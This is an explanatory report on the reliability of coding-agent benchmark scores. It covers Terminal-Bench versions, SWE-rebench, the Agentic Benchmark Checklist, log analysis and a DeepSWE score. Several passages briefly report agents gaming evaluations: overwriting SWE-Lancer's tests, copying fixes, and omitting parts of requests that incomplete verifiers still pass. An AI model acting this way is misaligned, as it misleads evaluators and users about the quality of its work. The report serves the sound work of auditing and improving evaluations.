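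Scores rose mainly because of repairs to tests that had rejected valid solutions. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, and these tasks account for 62.7% of the total change across the 28 tasks. One of them, which requires a single file that works as both C and Python, rose from 5% to 80%. Faults like this are present from the start, but they matter more as models improve, because better models find more valid solutions that the task's author didn't expect.

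Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of the benchmark. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points on the repaired version, but the two weakest agents scored lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

The ranking hardly changed by the usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation. If no agents are tied, it is

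ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places that each one moved. A value of 1 means an identical order. Buchanan and colleagues found 0.958, which for 19 agents means that the squared moves add up to about 48. Twelve agents moving two places each would give the same result. No agent moved more than three places, so the broad order is safe, but a claim that one agent is just ahead of another may not survive the repairs. The agents also varied widely in strength, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

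Conclusions about efficiency also changed. In an earlier version of the study, Buchanan and colleagues report that 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs on the repaired tasks had gone into work that version 2.1 accepts. A faulty benchmark can therefore make an agent look wasteful when it has completed the task.

### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.0

Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists the releases of Terminal-Bench, which has had five versions in about 15 months:

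| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set of tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, about 20 repaired |

*Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agents scored less than 65% on version 2.0 when it was new. By June 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 91.9% on version 2.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in a multi-agent mode, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Part of that increase comes from the repairs made in version 2.1.

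Terminal-Bench's maintainers wrote version 3.0 because the scores of leading models had bunched together. Terminal-Bench gives scores on both versions for six models. Their scores spanned 9 points on version 2.1, from 74.6% to 83.8%, and almost 20 points on 3.0, from 14.3% to 33.8%. The ranking also changed, with Grok 4.5 falling from second of the six to fourth. The two scales have little in common, so Claude Fable 5's drop from 84% to 34% means only that the tasks are harder.

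Version 4.0 came a month later. Terminal-Bench reports that the maintainers removed two tasks because they were saturated, two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused to do them, and two because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. They counted a task as saturated if every model in the latest generation of every family solved it five times out of five.

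This version also introduced the eight-hour time limit. Buchanan and colleagues had found that more than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ran out of time. When they extended the limits up to 32-fold, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, so much of the score had depended on speed under the shorter limits.

Removing saturated tasks lowers scores even if no model has changed. An agent that solves 34.4% of 74 tasks drops to 32.6% once the maintainers remove two tasks that it always solves. If they keep replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the benchmark never saturates, but its headline score can't show progress from one version to the next.

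Evaluators can now tell from the version number which results remain usable. A change in the first digit means the agents' task or environment has changed, so they have to run the agents again. A change in the second digit affects only the verifier, so they can regrade the saved work. A change in the third digit leaves old scores valid. Users of version 2.0 had no such guide, and the AI company Z.ai had published its own repaired edition. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's repairs to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

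### Adding recent tasks

A benchmark can also stay current by continually collecting new tasks. SWE-rebench, run by the cloud company Nebius, turns recent pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests into tasks, much as SWE-bench did. According to Nebius' *SWE-rebench*, every model runs in the same harness, and the maintainers mark a result as potentially contaminated if the task is older than the model's release. SWE-bench-Live, from researchers at Microsoft, also adds recent GitHub issues and builds the test environments automatically.

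*SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) reported 860 Python tasks in the collection in June 2026. The monthly batches were small, with 48 tasks for January and 57 for February. On the February tasks, SWE-rebench lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and the open-weight model GLM-5 with 62.8%.

Opus 4.6's published margin of error, 0.66 points, covers only variation between repeated runs. The choice of tasks adds an uncertainty of roughly ten points either way. Larger batches reduce the uncertainty from task choice, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the maintainers combined tasks from March, April and part of May 2026 into one batch of 110.

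New tasks shouldn't be in short supply. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated process that produced 32,079 tasks in 20 languages without manual checks. But unchecked tasks are likely to have the same kinds of faults as SWE-bench's, so evaluators get newer tasks but somewhat less reliable results.

### Better models or easier tasks?

A monthly score can rise because models improved, because the new tasks are easier or because the evaluators changed their method. Seven models have SWE-rebench scores for both January and February 2026, with most of the January figures coming from AI-Radar:

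| Model | January | February | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

The same models gained an average of 16 points between the two months. Someone who looked only at the leading score would have seen more than a year's worth of slow progress on Verified in four weeks.

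The rise has at least two possible causes, because the maintainers changed the method along with the tasks. They removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped a limit of 80 steps. For some tasks, they also told agents the names of the functions that the tests call, which prevents false rejections like the one in pylint-4551. The step limit may have mattered little, since the score rose only from 36.3% to 38.3% when the maintainers doubled the limit for one GPT-5 setting in 2025. They could separate the effects of the method and the tasks by running the same models on January's tasks with February's method.

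Even without knowing the cause, evaluators can remove its effect from comparisons between models. Let O₁ and O₂ be an old model's scores on the first and second batches, and N₂ a new model's score on the second. Then

N₂ − O₁ = (O₂ − O₁) + (N₂ − O₂)

The gap between two models' scores from different months combines the change in tasks and method with the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 scored 62.8% on the February tasks, 11.8 points above GPT-5.2's January score. But GPT-5.2's score rose 13.4 points between the two months, so GPT-5.4 was 1.6 points behind it on the same tasks.

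Old models are not rerun indefinitely, because companies withdraw them and SWE-rebench's maintainers regularly stop testing older ones. As a result, the February table has no scores for dozens of previously tested models. Comparing models a year apart then requires combining twelve month-to-month comparisons, and the errors accumulate. If each comparison has an independent margin of error of 5 points, the combined margin is about 17 points.

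The correction is also only an average. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 gained about 7 points more than Opus 4.6 did. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 6 points in January and trailed it by 1 in February. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line between the two versions of Terminal-Bench from the 19 agents that they ran on both:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scores 60% on version 2.0 should therefore score about 64.5% on version 2.1. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line, so for a single agent the conversion error can be larger than the gap someone wants to measure.

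Anchor tasks, which are repeated from one version of a benchmark to the next, let new models be compared with old ones without rerunning the old ones. Makers of school exams repeat some questions each year for the same reason. Suppose an old model scored 50% on last year's tasks overall and 50% on the anchors among them. A new model scores 65% on the same anchors but 45% on this year's new tasks. The new model is better, and its score on the new tasks is lower because they are harder.

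Anchors only work if their difficulty stays the same. If the new model had seen the anchor solutions in training, its 65% would be too high, and evaluators would overestimate both its progress and the difficulty of the new tasks. Evaluators therefore have to keep anchors private and check before each use that the reference solutions still pass. A benchmark could combine the two methods by running a few open-weight models and a private set of anchors with each new batch. If the open-weight models' scores on the anchors change, the environment or the method has changed.

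### Has the work moved away from the tasks?

Fourth, programmers may stop doing the kind of work that the tasks represent. This would not change agents' scores, but the scores would matter less.

Some benchmark makers believe that existing tasks no longer match the work people give coding agents. Terminal-Bench's maintainers designed version 3.0 around a broader view of computer work, with longer tasks and tasks that use graphics processors or several networked machines. Snorkel AI argues that people now give agents the work of senior engineers in short messages, and contrasts this with a SWE-bench Pro prompt of about 6,000 characters. Both organizations give reasons for choosing new tasks, but neither measured a change over time.

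The measured differences between benchmark tasks and real requests don't show drift either. Kim and colleagues found that developers give agents much less information than a GitHub issue contains, but issues were never written for agents, so this gap may have existed since SWE-bench was released.

Agents may be changing the work by writing more of the code that later agents have to edit. The AIDev dataset contains 456,000 agent-written pull requests, whereas nearly all of SWE-bench Verified's code dates from before coding agents existed. This change could make the work easier or harder. Agents may find code written by similar models easier to follow, but Cuadron and Gupta found that they fail more often when the code contains an earlier, unnoticed mistake. Their experiment doesn't show how many real projects contain such mistakes, or whether the number is growing.

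There is little direct evidence on drift, but maintainers of benchmarks that add tasks every month could collect more. They could run one open-weight model on every batch for several years, with the same harness and the same rules for selecting tasks, and record how much of each project's recent code agents wrote. If the model did steadily worse as that share rose, even among tasks of similar size in the same projects, agent-written code would be a likely cause.

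## Auditing a benchmark and reading a published score

Companies had been publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified and Pro for months before researchers found many of the benchmarks' faults. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help benchmark makers find such faults earlier. They drew on a review of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of misleading scores and their own experience building benchmarks.

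### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items in three parts:

- **Task validity** (10 items) covers the tools, the environment and the tasks. For example, the agent must have no access to the answers, and the makers must verify that each task is solvable.
- **Outcome validity** (20 items) covers the verifier. Different items apply to different kinds of grading. If a benchmark grades code with tests, its makers should have people check the tests and should measure their quality, for instance by how much of the code they run.
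- **Benchmark reporting** (13 items) covers what the makers publish, such as confidence intervals, known flaws and the score of an agent that does nothing.

A benchmark gets one point for each checklist item it satisfies. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks, and where it indicated a fault, they ran an experiment to measure the effect. They found that seven benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flawed verifiers, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

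These counts don't show how serious the flaws were. Faulty text matching made agents' scores on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, 5.2% too high, whereas SWE-Lancer let agents overwrite its tests, which could make a score meaningless. A points total has the same weakness, because a benchmark could satisfy 42 items and still be useless if its one failure let agents overwrite the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the conditions for trusting a passing score as a chain in which each broken link invalidates a different inference. A list of the failed items is therefore more useful than the total.

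Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development. The revision reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, an error large enough that it could have made a weak agent look dangerous. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction.

The checklist is most thorough on verifiers and on keeping answers away from the agent during a run, and it covers other questions about a score only briefly. One item requires the benchmark's makers to explain how the tasks relate to the ability they want to measure, but not to show that the tasks represent real work. Another covers contamination, and a third requires the makers to state whether the benchmark evaluates a model or an agent framework. Two more call for a frozen setup and continued updates to the challenges. The makers can do both by releasing numbered versions.

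No item on the checklist covers the reasoning effort used to get a particular score, or how many harnesses a company tried before publishing its best result. The checklist is for judging benchmarks, so a company can still publish a misleading score on a benchmark that satisfies every item.

### Reading the agents' logs

An agent's log records its instructions, each command it ran, the output it received and the final grade. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study these logs systematically, because a pass or a fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result. They also argue that better benchmark design isn't enough, since designers can't foresee every shortcut.

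Reading logs can reveal copied fixes, but it can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In another case, a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, a set of tasks for autonomous agents. Readers can also use logs to distinguish failures that receive the same score. An agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the project can both score zero.

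Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-bench's airline tasks, the same set on which an agent that did nothing passed 38%. They measured how often leading agents solved a task in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this result by nearly 50%. Both findings can hold because an agent that does nothing can pass some tasks while flaws in others make a competent agent fail. Requiring five successes also magnifies the effect of these flaws, since one misunderstanding is enough to fail.

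The agents' records can also show how the prompt affected their behavior. Shi reports that SWE-bench Pro's prompt told agents that the tests were taken care of and they didn't need to write any. In the runs that Datacurve examined, this discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from testing their own work. DeepSWE's prompt doesn't mention writing tests, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote their own in most runs on that benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. The two benchmarks also have different tasks, so the best way to measure the prompt's effect would be to rerun Pro without the statement about tests.

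Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting averaged 88 steps and $21.63 per attempt on the DeepSWE leaderboard, according to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). Four attempts at each of 113 tasks come to about 40,000 steps and $9,800. Nobody is likely to read logs of that length in full, so evaluators have other models do most of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs far less than running more evaluations.

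But the reading models make mistakes, and how much these matter depends on what evaluators want to learn. To find out whether an agent ever deletes a database, they can have a model flag anything suspicious, then check the few flagged runs themselves. Estimating how often agents cheat is harder. A model that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would flag about 23 of those 452 attempts even if no agent had cheated. Evaluators therefore have to check a sample by hand, including runs that the model didn't flag.

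### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Most people who use a score never see the logs or the audits. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that some tests checked for requirements the tasks never stated, or that OpenAI no longer uses the benchmark for its strongest models.

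Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail with its scores. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which hidden details the tests require, what the makers did about leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a second score on that part. Companies would have to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks.

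OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro fell short of this standard because the company published its findings but no labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much its two reviews of Pro agreed, or calculate an agent's score on the tasks that passed both. With labels, anyone who had the agent's result for each task could calculate that score in minutes.

The main argument against publishing everything is that it speeds up exposure, since lists of hidden requirements and logs of successful runs help a model pass the tasks. Publishing a private benchmark's tasks so that outsiders could audit them would remove the protection that privacy gave the benchmark.

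Much of an audit trail is safe to publish, though. A label such as "pylint-4551: overly strict test" lets others exclude the task without revealing the function name that the test requires. If a test needs a particular name, benchmark makers can put it in the prompt, as Dan and colleagues did when they repaired Pro. Every agent then sees the name, so there is no hidden requirement left to disclose. Secrecy also matters less once a benchmark is no longer useful for ranking new models. OpenAI could release its labels for Verified and Pro with little harm, and this would help researchers who still study those benchmarks.

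Private benchmarks are harder to audit. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, including work on billing and taxes, from codebases the company licensed from other businesses. Each of eight systems made 80 attempts, or eight per task if the runs were evenly divided. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The tasks are closer to company work than most public ones, but outsiders can't check them for faults, and with only ten tasks the score's margin of error could be as large as 30 points either way. An independent auditor could examine the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults of each kind. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than relying only on the company that made the benchmark.

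### A score on DeepSWE

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.3% on DeepSWE v1.1, averaged over five trials. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a third-party list of scores, attributes the figure to the model's system card. If every trial covered all 113 tasks, the model passed about 420 of 565 attempts.

Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026. Its tasks come from Shipped, a platform where programmers compete to create challenges. Many of these programmers maintain or regularly contribute to the projects in their tasks. All 91 projects are actively developed and have more than 500 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* reports per-task medians of 273 words of instructions, 612 lines added by the reference solution and 38 hidden behavior tests.

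The tasks represent substantial, clearly described changes to open-source software fairly well, but that is only one part of programming. Shi acknowledges that finding bugs and refactoring are underrepresented, and that some prompts hint at a method. A high score may not carry over to other work. In Cognition's September results, SWE-2 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 5.6 points on DeepSWE v1.1 but trailed it by 28.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Fable 5.1 also scored 67.4% on DeepSWE but 38.8% on Real-SWE, though Real-SWE's ten tasks are too few to show how much harder company code is.

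### Outside checks of DeepSWE's verifiers

Five days after DeepSWE's release, June Kim (2026) published an oracle check of all 113 tasks in *Auditing DeepSWE*. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. At first every reference solution failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when run individually. Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in outside software.

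Datacurve repaired outdated software and removed unreliable tests in version 1.1, but its announcement doesn't list the repaired tasks. If those four tasks were still impossible, Fable 5.2 would have passed about 77% of its attempts on the other 109, so these faults could have lowered its score by at most about three points.

False passes are harder to rule out, because Zhang, Bai and colleagues showed that some of the verifiers accept incomplete solutions. Shi reports that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in about two thirds of the runs that Datacurve examined. For example, they added support for ordinary function calls but not for asynchronous ones, which let a program continue while it waits for a result. If the tests don't check the omitted part, the agent passes with unfinished work. Datacurve's audit found very few false passes, but it took place months before Fable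 5.2 came out. Someone would have to review a sample of the new model's passing patches to know whether the rate is still low. Even a correct pass doesn't show that a maintainer would merge the code.

### Exposure since the release

Kim tested whether DeepSWE's tasks were new by searching one project's code, pull requests and issues for an existing solution. Kim found none and recommended checking the other tasks. Datacurve then searched the original projects and found no similar implementations as of June 5. Version 1.1 removes later commits from the agent's copy of the project, and Epoch AI reports that agents run without internet access.

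However, the tasks have been public since May. Harbor's page for the benchmark shows that the download includes the reference solutions, and Datacurve also publishes records of agents' runs. Fable 5.2 came out more than five months later, so it could have been trained on this material. A new set of tasks by the same contributors would provide a useful comparison.

Another uncertainty is that Datacurve's main business is making training data for coding models. A customer's model trained on similar tasks could improve more on DeepSWE than on other programming work, even if it never saw the benchmark's own tasks. There is no evidence that this happened with Fable 5.2.

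### An unnamed harness and close rivals

Datacurve runs every model on its public leaderboard in mini-swe-agent, a simple common harness. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 itself, and LLM Reference notes that the system card describes a standard configuration without naming the harness. The other leading scores come from a mixture of setups:

| Model | Score | Tested by | Harness in LLM Reference's list |
|---|---|---|---|
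| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | Not recorded |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | mini-swe-agent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot | Claude Code |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | Not named |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | mini-swe-agent |

These five scores are within five points of one another, and a change of harness alone could produce a gap that large. Datacurve based its claim that mini-swe-agent does as well as each company's own harness on ten tasks, with one run per combination. Kim points out that this is too little data to detect a difference of a few points.

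A single column of scores in a launch report may combine several methods, which can be hard to see. According to the developer site Tenten, Meta compared its Muse Spark 1.3 with rival scores that could come from Meta's own tests, an official leaderboard or the rival company.

The choice of tasks adds a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points to Fable 5.2's score. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by the equivalent of less than one task. The score doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-6 Astra, or worse than Gemini 4 Argon.

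### How long the score will remain useful

The version number matters even though the tasks stayed the same. Datacurve ran ten configurations on both versions, and their scores changed by anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 9.1. The average change was less than one point, so the new version isn't clearly easier or harder overall. But an apparent improvement of a few points from version 1 to version 1.1 could come from the revision or from chance.

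DeepSWE isn't saturated yet, since the leading models still fail more than a fifth of their attempts. But the best score rose from 70% in June to 79% in October, and several models now have similar scores. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports five benchmarks in its main table but omits DeepSWE, which was in the company's September table. This may mean companies are moving to harder benchmarks, although one company's choice is weak evidence.

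At most, the 74.3% score shows that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's configuration passed behavior tests in about three quarters of its attempts at 113 substantial, clearly specified changes to open-source projects. If exposure to the tasks during training raised the score only a little and the verifiers remained accurate for this model, its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind would probably be between 66% and 82%.
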